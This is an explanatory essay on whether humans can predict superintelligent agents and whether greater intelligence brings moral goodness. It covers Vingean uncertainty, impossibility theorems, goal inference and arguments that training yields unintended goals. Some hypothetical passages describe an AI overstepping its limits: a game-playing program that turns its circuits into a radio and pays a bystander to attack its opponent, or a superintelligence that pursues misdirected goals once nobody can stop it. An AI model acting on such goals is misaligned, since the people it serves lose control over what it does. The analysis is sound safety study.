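# Predicting far more intelligent beings, and whether a smarter society would be better

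## What is being predicted, and what "smarter" and "better" mean

Science fiction writers have long asked whether people can predict the behaviour of beings far more intelligent than themselves, and philosophers of artificial intelligence have taken up the question more recently. Both usually also ask whether greater intelligence makes a person, a society or a machine morally better. The two questions bear on superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, and people who answer one tend to assume an answer to the other.

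Vernor Vinge, an American novelist who taught at San Diego State University, ran into the first question while writing fiction. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about intelligence amplification, which means using technology to make an existing mind smarter. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human being. He recalled in *True Names and Other Dangers* that he once tried something similar, and that John Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, turned it down with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

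Vinge thought this was true of the future as well as of fiction. He concluded that once minds greater than human ones exist, extrapolation breaks down and humans can no longer understand the world. He called that point the singularity, first on a conference panel in 1982 and then in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which is the earliest use recorded in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote of an "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had begun to feel. Ten years later he told Blaschke, in the interview *Vernor Vinge*, that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. His favourite illustration, which he gave in another interview, *Vernor Vinge*, in the magazine Lightspeed, was that a time traveller could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain in a day or two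 but could never explain it to a goldfish. A friend in robotics objected that the new world would make sense to anyone who got smarter along with it. Vinge agreed, which limits his claim to people who stay as they are.

Campbell's verdict is narrower than the conclusion Vinge drew from it. To write a scene about a man with amplified intelligence, an author has to supply what the man says and does, line by line, which a less intelligent author can't do. But that author may still have some idea of what the man wants or how the story ends.

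### Actions, outcomes and goals

*Belief in intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, uses a drive to the airport to show that someone can predict the outcome of an agent's actions without being able to predict the actions. A local friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, the visitor has almost no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Yet the visitor is sure they will reach the airport, and was sure before getting into the car. The visitor would have made the same prediction if the friend had lived in another part of town and every turn had been different.

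One reader of the essay replied that this is not strange. Anyone can predict the temperature of a room whose thermostat is set to 20°C, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reply seems right, and it explains why the airport example works. A system that picks each action for its effect on the result will vary its actions with the circumstances and keep the result steady, and it does not need high intelligence to do this. High ability makes the actions even harder to predict. In a rich domain, a less capable agent cannot predict exactly what a more capable one will do, because it could then do as well itself. The reference site Arbital calls this rule *Vinge's Principle*.

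The visitor's confidence also depends on knowing where the friend intends to go. If a kidnapper who knew the streets equally well were driving, the prediction would fail, even though the driving would be just as good. Reaching the airport is also only an instrumental goal, something the friend wants as a means to something else. The friend's final goal, which is wanted for its own sake, might be the visitor's comfort or a quiet house, and the route and arrival would look the same in either case.

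Final goals thus have to be predicted separately. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Alice, who likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, who has the opposite tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Alice has ordered badly and Bob has ordered well. Someone who doesn't know their tastes can't tell which of them is good at ordering.

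So to forecast the outcome, we need to estimate the agent's ability and know something about its goal. We already assume that a superintelligence is highly capable, but we don't know its goal.

### Two meanings of "smarter"

People who study machine intelligence mostly mean the ability to get things done. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions, picked out the features that kept recurring and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still counts it among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter's longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turns the sentence into a formula:

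$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ ranges over a very large set $E$ of computable environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Nobody can compute the sum exactly because $K$ is uncomputable, and the formula is useful mostly because it makes the idea precise. The reward stands for whatever counts as success in a given environment, and the formula doesn't restrict what that may be. Intelligence in this sense is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many domains, and it doesn't imply any particular goals.

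A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how intelligence would then differ from wealth or power, since rich people also get what they want. The best answer in the thread was that wealth is outside the agent, so an agent moved to a different environment may lose its money but will keep its intelligence. That is a good reason for Legg and Hutter to insist on a wide range of environments.

If Anyone Builds It divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Predictions can all be checked against the same reality, and scoring forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what then happened rewards honest probabilities. Good forecasters who start from the same information therefore tend towards the same forecasts. Skill at steering doesn't determine the destination, so two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. The site summarizes the difference as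 "Accuracy converges; steering does not." The example of the generals shows that equal skill can serve opposed aims, but not how often very able minds would in fact end up with opposed aims.

Psychologists who study people usually work with test scores. Intelligence tests measure cognitive ability, and testers usually report it as IQ, on a scale that sets the population's mean at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the top 2 per cent. An IQ of 190 is six standard deviations above it. If the normal curve held that far out, which no tester could check, about one person in a billion would score that high, or eight people now alive. Because IQ ranks people against other people, an IQ of 1,000 for some future machine would be meaningless.

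Test results also mean something different when a machine produces them. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, yet nobody took that pair for a new kind of mind. In an article about Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, the University of Sydney (2026) argued that people who study for a test gain understanding along the way, whereas developers who tune a model for a test get a model that is better at the test. The contrast is too sharp, since students also cram, but it is a reason not to interpret a machine's score the way we would a person's.

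### From human differences to other minds

Most of the evidence on intelligence and good conduct compares people with higher and lower scores, and it may not apply to a mind far outside the human range. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures all possible minds as a space in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. He argues that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different because people judge difference by comparing humans with one another, although the two brains would look nearly identical side by side. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can greatly affect how a brain functions. His picture therefore suggests that other minds could differ from ours far more than we differ from each other, but it doesn't measure how much.

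People with IQs of 90 and 130 differ in test performance but have much else in common. Both groups need food, fear injury, protect their children, resent free-riders and care about their reputations. If a study finds that the higher scorers are more honest, it shows what extra ability does in a creature with those motives. Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things. Even if it did, extending a trend far past the last data point would still be statistically unreliable.

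How much this matters depends on which kind of smarter being is meant. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, argues that augmented humans would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and it makes its reassuring claim only for *modestly* smarter ones. Evidence about humans is at least relevant to them. Vinge made a related distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. The weak kind is something like a human mind that runs very fast. The strong kind would be a difference in kind, and he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Findings about people might hold for weak superhumanity, at least early on, but it is hard to see why they should hold for strong superhumanity.

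Vinge thought that humans had evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with that history.

### Three meanings of "better"

The claim that smarter means better can mean that smarter individuals lie less or hurt fewer people, that members of a smarter group cooperate instead of free-riding, or that a smarter society fares better or is safer. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of human intelligence amplification (any method that makes living or future people substantially more intelligent), is mainly about society. It argues that more intelligence would probably lower the risk of human extinction, and that people with more power to understand and affect the world get more of what they value, which includes helping their families and societies. The essay allows for exceptions, and its argument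 about risk could hold even if nobody became kinder.

A group can be better in one of these senses without being better in the others. Members of a cartel who never cheat one another cooperate well, but their customers pay higher prices. A vaccine can make a town safer even if everyone in it is as selfish as before. So evidence that clever people cooperate well in a laboratory game is only indirect evidence that a cleverer country would be safer.

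Vinge doubted that the classical frame of "good" and "evil" would fit the new era. He thought that frame assumed isolated minds that stay the same and communicate slowly, and he expected minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves. He still expected some notions of ethics to apply. If he was right, calling one individual better than another would be the first thing to stop making sense, because there would be no stable individuals to compare, though we could still ask whether the remaining humans were safe.

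### Moral competence and moral motivation

Even for one person, acting well takes both moral competence and moral motivation, which ordinary praise doesn't distinguish. Moral competence is knowing moral norms, foreseeing harm and being able to justify a judgement. Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. A skilled swindler may foresee exactly how a pensioner will suffer and be able to explain why fraud is wrong, but he lacks moral motivation. A loving grandparent who gives a feverish child aspirin, unaware that it can be dangerous to children, has the motivation but lacks some of the competence.

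Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, define moral competence in different ways. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which includes conduct. Yet the five abilities they assess all concern judgement: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, attaching moral reasons to them, reaching a coherent verdict and noticing when information is missing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) limits competence to judgement and uses "moral agency" for the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. It adds that even applying the word "competence" to language models is open to dispute. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which acceptable answers show only moral performance,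 and competence requires that they come from morally appropriate reasons.

Motivation is harder to define. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of what language models can do, treats it as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs under pressure, for example when a user tries to trick it into something harmful. This is testable, but a sincere fanatic would pass the test, because it measures commitment to principles without checking whether they are good. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some justified their choices in terms typical of the high end of a scale of moral reasoning, even though the choices themselves belonged at the low end. These models may have learned to talk this way without doing the reasoning. Either way, a good moral argument from a model is weak evidence about what the model will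 do.

We would expect a smarter being to be capable of more moral competence, because foreseeing harm is a form of prediction and knowing norms is a form of knowledge. But caring depends on a being's goals, so anyone who expects a smarter being to be kinder is already predicting what its goals will be. This expectation is common. John Danaher's *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) says people like to think that wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence, because that is how they see intelligent humans. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which would mean that greater intelligence does not guarantee kindness.

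If we accept Vinge's conclusion at full strength, the world after superintelligence is unknowable, so we can't know whether a superintelligence would be kind or malicious, and we can't consistently take comfort in its wisdom. It also isn't enough to predict that such a being would behave well while people can still reward or punish it. A shopkeeper may be honest because customers come back, but that reason lasts only as long as they can shop elsewhere. A being far more capable than everyone around it might have few reasons of that sort, so anyone who forecasts lasting kindness has to predict what the being wants for its own sake.

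## Can a less capable mind forecast a more capable one's actions?

According to Vinge's principle, a less capable mind usually can't predict a more capable one's exact actions. A chess player who always knew where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move next could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Arbital limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play and to predictors working without machine aid, but people tend to omit these conditions when they repeat it.

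Programmers who want a program to play better chess than they do can't know its moves in advance, any more than its opponents can. Anyone who designs a more capable successor must likewise approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. But Deep Blue's programmers still knew how the program chose its moves and that it would try to win.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point about Stockfish 17, a far stronger modern program. They write that they couldn't predict its moves in a match against them but could easily predict the winner. They expect the same of AIs that act in the real world: the smarter the AI, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals. This combination of less certainty about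 an agent's actions and more certainty about the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

This can look incoherent, because a chess game consists only of its moves. A thought experiment sharpens the problem and solves it.

Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. If she knows only the rules and there are twenty legal moves, she can give each one 5 per cent. She will be well calibrated, since over many such positions the moves she gave 5 per cent will be played 5 per cent of the time. A second player, RandomBlue, plays a separate game and picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would give Deep Blue's moves in that position. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players in every position, yet she expects Deep Blue to beat nearly anyone and RandomBlue to lose to nearly anyone.

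These beliefs would contradict each other if the observer were logically omniscient, meaning that she knew everything that follows from what she already believes. Against a given opponent, the probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If her forecasts for the two players agree in every position, the products agree for every possible game. The rules of chess settle who won each game, so adding up the probabilities of the games each player wins must give both the same chance of winning. No actual observer is logically omniscient, and nobody could do that sum, because there are far too many possible games.

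Being unable to do a calculation doesn't by itself justify expecting opposite results, though. Suppose that three of the twenty legal moves in some position keep the advantage, the other seventeen throw it away, and the observer can't tell which are which. Deep Blue will play one of the three, but since she doesn't know which they are, 5 per cent for each of the twenty is a fair forecast. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, has a 15 per cent chance of choosing one of the three, and less than one chance in ten thousand of doing so five times in a row. So she makes the same forecast for both players about which move comes next, but very different forecasts about whether it will be good. The rules determine which moves are good, so a logically omniscient observer would know the three and would not give Deep Blue a 5 per cent chance of playing any of the others.

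She should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which player made it. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought was poor, she should conclude that she misjudged it, because Deep Blue rated it above the alternatives. If RandomBlue plays the same move, she should conclude that it randomly picked a bad move and that the game will end sooner than she thought.

A reader of *Belief in intelligence* contrasted Kasparov with a pinball machine. If we know the chances that the ball will bounce left or right at each point, we can prove that it will reach the bottom, but we can't work out who will win a chess game from the chances of each of Kasparov's moves. *Belief in intelligence* compares Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player can only guess that either man will make the best move she can find, so her guess is the same for both, and her belief that Kasparov is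 stronger can only affect the result she expects. This suggests a small correction to the usual description of Vingean uncertainty. Once an observer is more or less guessing the moves, more skill in the player can't make her much less sure of them, but it can keep making her surer of the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares were surprised that this isn't a standard idea in computer science, though part of it is at least fifty years old. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1970s described uncertainty in chess as "uncertainty introduced into a perfectly certain environment" by an inability to compute. Simon was describing the limits of the person choosing a move, and the thought experiment applies the same idea to a person watching somebody else choose.

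### The same point in numbers

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, and the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. If the difference is $D$ points, the expected score is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

With a gap of 800 points this is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91, and a gap of 1,200 gives 0.999.

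Suppose the weaker player has a 50 per cent chance of guessing each of the stronger player's 40 moves, and that the guesses are independent. Her chance of guessing them all is $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. Even if she had a 90 per cent chance on each move, it would be only about 1.5 per cent. Real guesses aren't independent, since a player who sees through a plan will get several moves right together, so the true figure would be higher, though still far below 0.99.

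People can confidently predict who will win a game without analysing any moves, because the players' ratings are based on their past games. A new superintelligence would have no such record for most of the things it might attempt. People who are sure it would succeed at them are relying on a general belief about what intelligence can do, which may well be right but is weaker evidence than a rating.

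### A proof by contradiction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn Vinge's principle into a theorem. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

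Yampolskiy's proof shows only that a person would mispredict at least one of a superintelligence's decisions. She might be right about most of the others. When an opponent leaves a queen undefended for no good reason, a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will take it. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that his result allows for statistical prediction that does better than chance. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) go further in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems. They question the proof's definition of "superhuman", note that it doesn't exclude imperfect predictions that are good enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

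The proof also depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. If somebody predicted every decision of an impressive new system, the proof would only show that the system was not a superintelligence, not that she had made a mistake.

The inference from predicting a system's decisions to being as smart as the system is weaker still. A reader of Arbital's page asked whether we could simply carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. We could in principle, but a program that checks a million positions a second does more in that second than a person checking one position a second could do in eleven days. A second computer running the same program on the same position would also produce the move, however, and its owner could read it off the screen without being any better at chess. That is why Arbital's version of the principle excludes machine aid. To predict a powerful agent in the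 real world this way, the copy would need exactly the inputs that the original is going to get, which nobody has in advance, and the copy would be a second powerful agent to worry about.

The argument also fails in simple domains. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses properly can play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them, and we could say beforehand which moves would be good enough. Yampolskiy suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. This fails for noughts and crosses and for the results of chess games, which get less surprising as the difference grows.

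A guarantee about a program's results doesn't require a list of its actions. Programmers can prove that a sorting program will put a billion names in alphabetical order, even though nobody can say offhand which name will be 400-millionth. A software engineer would therefore naturally doubt Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. Whether anyone could give a comparable proof for a superintelligence is a much harder question, and Vinge's principle doesn't settle it.

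### What the stronger theorems cover

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a rigorously proved result from 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs' behaviour has a certain property and other programs' behaviour lacks it, no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is printing the number 7 at some point. If a procedure could always detect this, we could find out whether any given program P ever stops by writing a new program that silently runs P and then prints 7, and checking whether the new program ever prints 7. But Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

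According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the claim that we can't stop a superintelligence from doing harm by recognizing its intent ahead of time comes from this theorem. The theorem does rule out a perfect harm detector that works on every program. But this limit doesn't depend on a gap in intelligence, since the programs that defeat the detector may be quite unintelligent, and a superintelligent computer couldn't build the detector either. People can still prove things about one particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind, as with the sorting program.

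A related idea, which Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility, is that for some systems there is no quicker way to find out what they do than to run them. But Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules) and found that some irreducible systems become predictable if we ignore the small-scale details and ask only about the large-scale pattern, much as we might predict who will win a game without predicting the moves.

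*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) addresses more directly what a good predictor needs. Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author on the definition of intelligence, considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that even with unlimited time, memory and data, every predictor fails to learn some sequence. His proof constructs such a sequence by getting the predictor's guess for each digit, writing down the opposite, and showing it the result before the next guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. Letting it answer in probabilities doesn't help much, because a similar construction can limit it to about the success rate of a coin toss.

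The program that writes this contrary sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. From this Legg derives his main result. If a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence whose complexity is at most $n$, then

$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $K$ is again the length of the shortest program and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $p$ or $n$. The predictor can't learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$, and the predictor must be about as complex as the sequence. Powerful general predictors therefore have to be complex themselves.

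This limit applies to predictors that must cope with everything. A very simple predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually learn a sequence that opens with a billion random digits and continues with zeros forever. For any one computable sequence, there is also a predictor hardly more complex than the program that generates it, since the predictor can run that program. Someone forecasting one particular machine that she knows a good deal about therefore doesn't face Legg's problem in full. Complexity in his sense also isn't the same as intelligence, since a long string of random digits is highly complex but not intelligent. However, the contrary sequence shows that an agent with a copy of someone's prediction method, and a reason to thwart her, can be unpredictable to her without being more intelligent than she is.

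*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) is about two players who each gain from being unpredictable. In its main example, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails every day. If the pennies match, B buys A a treat, and if they differ, A buys one for B. The treat is an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which faces are showing. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

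If A predicts that B will play tails, then A, being rational, is certain to play tails too. If B predicts well, she foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random, so that only the odds can be predicted. But a rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to her, given what she expects the other player to do. The values she places on the outcomes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, while her expectations at a given point can take only finitely many values, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. At least one player therefore predicts badly in every round.

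That simple version assumes players who care only about their current payoff. Foster and Young extend it to players who look ahead, in two-person zero-sum games where every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their options. If payoffs are slightly uncertain and the players learn only from each other's observed actions, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other. In Foster and Young's own copy of the paper, at least one player is badly wrong in almost every period, whereas in the published abstract such errors occur "a positive fraction of the time".

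Both players are perfectly rational, but they struggle to predict each other because their interests conflict and each can react to the other. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road have no such conflict, so each wants the other to know what they are about to do. An onlooker may do better than the players, since under some learning rules the long-run average of play settles into a regular pattern even though neither player can predict the next round. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that further assumptions can restore predictability. Foster and Young's paper includes one example, an earlier theorem by Kalai and Lehrer showing that players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies their opponents are using. These results suggest that a superintelligent machine that opposes us and watches how we respond would be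 harder to forecast than an equally capable one that does neither.

### Replies to the "unknowable" future

Vinge claimed that the world after superintelligence is unknowable, and none of these theorems comes close to showing that. Yampolskiy quotes two people who disagreed with Vinge. One is Bostrom, who wasn't at all sure that superintelligence would be unpredictable and offered some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to start colonizing space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. He also argued that humans should be able to influence the values of these minds, since humans will create them. Because very powerful minds would reshape the world to suit their values, he thought we could forecast the world by working out those values.

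Some of these predictions are safer than others. The prediction about space rests only on the assumption that most goals are easier to reach with more resources, an example of instrumental convergence. The one about competing agents relies on economics, which works tolerably well for humans even though nobody knows what each trader is thinking. The one about values would be the most informative, but it depends on builders giving a machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. He added that even if we knew the values, it might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them.

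The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and called it ridiculous to say that we can't make useful predictions. He argued that predicting only requires giving some futures more probability than others, so ruling some out counts as prediction. Physics rules out many futures. If relativity is right, for example, no machine will send a signal faster than light, however intelligent it is. This seems correct, and it is enough to refute Vinge's claim taken literally. But relativity is equally compatible with humans flourishing and with humans dying out. Nielsen himself wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are what most people who ask about the future want to know about.

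### Strategies that rely on unknown facts

In chess, an observer can't tell which move Deep Blue will choose, but she can list all the moves it could choose. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes cases where she can't list all the options. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if humans can't consider all the strategies it might use. It is *strongly* uncontainable if it can win by using facts the observer doesn't know, so that she wouldn't recognize the strategy as a winning one even if she saw it in advance.

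Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. If asked whether the device would cool the house, he would probably say no. So this kind of ignorance can make forecasts of outcomes wrong, as well as forecasts of actions. An observer who knows what an agent wants may still wrongly conclude that it can't get it.

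An agent can be uncontainable in one setting and containable in another. A strong chess program can make moves a novice would never imagine, but the novice knows it won't knock over the board. Conversely, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can guarantee only a draw on the grid, but it would have options beyond the grid if it could turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to attack its opponent. Surprising behaviour doesn't prove superior ability, since a program that is worse than humans overall may consider options that humans never do.

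How often strong uncontainability would arise depends on how well we know the domain. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people keep discovering surprising ways to manipulate one another. Another argument is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although people in both were biologically the same, and we have no special reason to think that ours is the first generation to have found all the relevant laws. This historical argument seems strong for technology and persuasion, and weak for things like the speed of light, where a great deal of evidence already supports the known limit.

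### When the outcome is unpredictable too

Unlike a chess program, an agent acting in the world can have a goal we don't know, and its actions have effects beyond a game. If we don't know its goal, we can't predict the outcome, just as a passenger can't predict where a kidnapper will drive. Yampolskiy notes that even the designers may know the goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better", which very different outcomes could satisfy.

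Side effects are a problem even when we know the agent's goal exactly. There are many ways to reach any given result, and Yampolskiy thinks most of them would do harm along the way. Under Vingean uncertainty, we can be confident only about the outcomes the agent is steering towards. Everything else we care about depends on its actions, which we can't predict. For example, we can be confident that Deep Blue will win a chess game, but not that it will still have both bishops at the end. It will give up a bishop whenever that helps it win, and we would have to predict its moves to know whether it will.

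## Can its goals be forecast?

Knowing that a capable agent will get what it wants is useful only if we know what it wants. The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, but Bostrom, who defends the thesis, suggested that we may still be able to predict them by looking at what the designers intended, any human mind that served as the agent's template, and the means that almost every goal requires.

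### What the designers intended

We can forecast a machine's goal before it exists by finding out who will build it and what they will want, but only if the designers can make it stably pursue the goal they choose. Bostrom assumed that they could, although he noted that it might not be easy.

Developers train today's language models by adjusting billions of numbers until the models' answers score well, rather than by programming in a goal. They therefore infer most of what they know about a model's goals from its behaviour.

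Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone never settles what an agent wants. Their subject was machines that try to learn human preferences, but the proof applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which scores how much it wants things, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all its mistakes. The behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the agent would do in every situation. To infer what the agent wants, an observer who knows $\pi$ has to find a planner and a reward for which $p(R)=\pi$, but many pairs always fit.

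Suppose a chess player, Nora, loses every game, always choosing a losing move over a winning one. Perhaps she wants to lose and is very good at it. Perhaps she wants to win but always picks the worst move for that purpose. Or perhaps she has no preferences and moves mechanically. All three explanations predict the same move in every position, so watching her play another thousand games wouldn't show which is right.

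Most people who lose at chess aren't like this. They take a free queen when they notice it and leave it when they don't, and we naturally say that they want to win but aren't very good. That explanation has a mirror image. Let $-p$ be a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The mirror-image player wants to lose, but she is so bad at losing that she plays exactly like someone struggling to win. We can even describe an ordinary weak player as flawless if we assign a reward of 1 to each move she would in fact make and 0 to any other.

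Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these silly ones. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg did for predictors. A program that lists a player's moves needs only a line or two more to describe her as flawless, perfectly perverse or indifferent. The everyday explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which tactics she overlooks and how much worse she gets when she is tired. Its mirror image, in which she wants to lose, adds only a pair of minus signs. Preferring simplicity therefore tends to favour the silly explanations, and it can't distinguish someone who wants to win from someone who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the everyday explanation is longer but didn't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which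 the everyday explanation was a single character.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they say what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wants are likely. A common one in machine learning is that agents make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones:

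$$P(a)\propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is what action $a$ is worth to the agent, and $\beta$ is a positive number that is larger for more reliable agents. Suppose another player takes a free queen 70 per cent of the time and leaves it the other 30. The formula then implies that taking the queen is worth more to her than leaving it, which suggests that she wants to win. This inference depends on the assumption that $\beta$ is positive. If $\beta$ could be negative, the mirror-image player would fit the same figures.

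This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If a player falls into the same trap in every game, the formula implies that she likes being trapped. Some researchers therefore assume particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences.

Another approach is to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Each explanation could be written as a short program that produces the same call, and we could tell the two programs apart by reading them. But reading them helps only if a variable named "chance of winning" stands for that, and nobody has labelled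 the variables in a brain or a neural network.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to inferring a superintelligence's goals than Nora's. If we assume that a superintelligence is competent, we can dismiss the perverse and indifferent explanations. Earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite showed that we could then narrow down its goals by watching it in a wide enough range of environments. But these would have to include environments in which nobody could stop it, and nobody could safely run that test. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer also knows what the agent would do in every situation, so she could predict its behavior without knowing its goals. Real observers have seen an agent in only some situations and need to know its goals to predict what it will do in others.

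### Does training produce the goal it aims at?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the designers of a superintelligence would fail to give it the goal they intend. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers slightly in whatever direction improves its score. In "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this produces drives related to the score only in complicated ways.

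Their main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who enjoy sex and sweet, fatty food rather than people who aim to copy their genes. For our ancestors, these tastes led to children and adequate nutrition. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people with the same tastes later invented Oreos and Doritos, so a small difference between what people pursued and what selection favoured became a large one when technology improved. Contraception and artificial sweeteners are even clearer cases, because they provide the pleasure without the children or calories that made it useful for spreading genes.

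In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that current AIs are acquiring strange impulses, a little like a squirrel's instincts, and that a superintelligence would inherit a jumble of misdirected goals from such a stage. They present this as one of many ways things could go wrong. They predict that training will fail to produce the intended goals, but not which goals it will produce instead. This forecast is hard to check in advance, because an AI's goals might match ours closely until it can invent a way to satisfy its own without serving ours, much as humans invented contraception.

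A common objection is that many people still want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* that people have accepted the trade whenever technology has let them have more of what they like, such as sex without reproduction. They expect that people would also give up their DNA for longer, healthier lives if they could, and that AIs might treat friendliness similarly, keeping only a pointless shadow of it. Nobody has been offered that exchange, so this part is a guess. Still, the objection isn't very reassuring, because many couples have one or two children when they could afford to raise six. A superintelligence that cared about humans to that extent might do much less for us than we would like.

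Other critics argue that training differs from evolution in important ways. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in most species whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information to the next generation. Natural selection could therefore shape what people want only indirectly and very slowly. Developers who dislike a model's behaviour can train the same model against that behaviour the next day.

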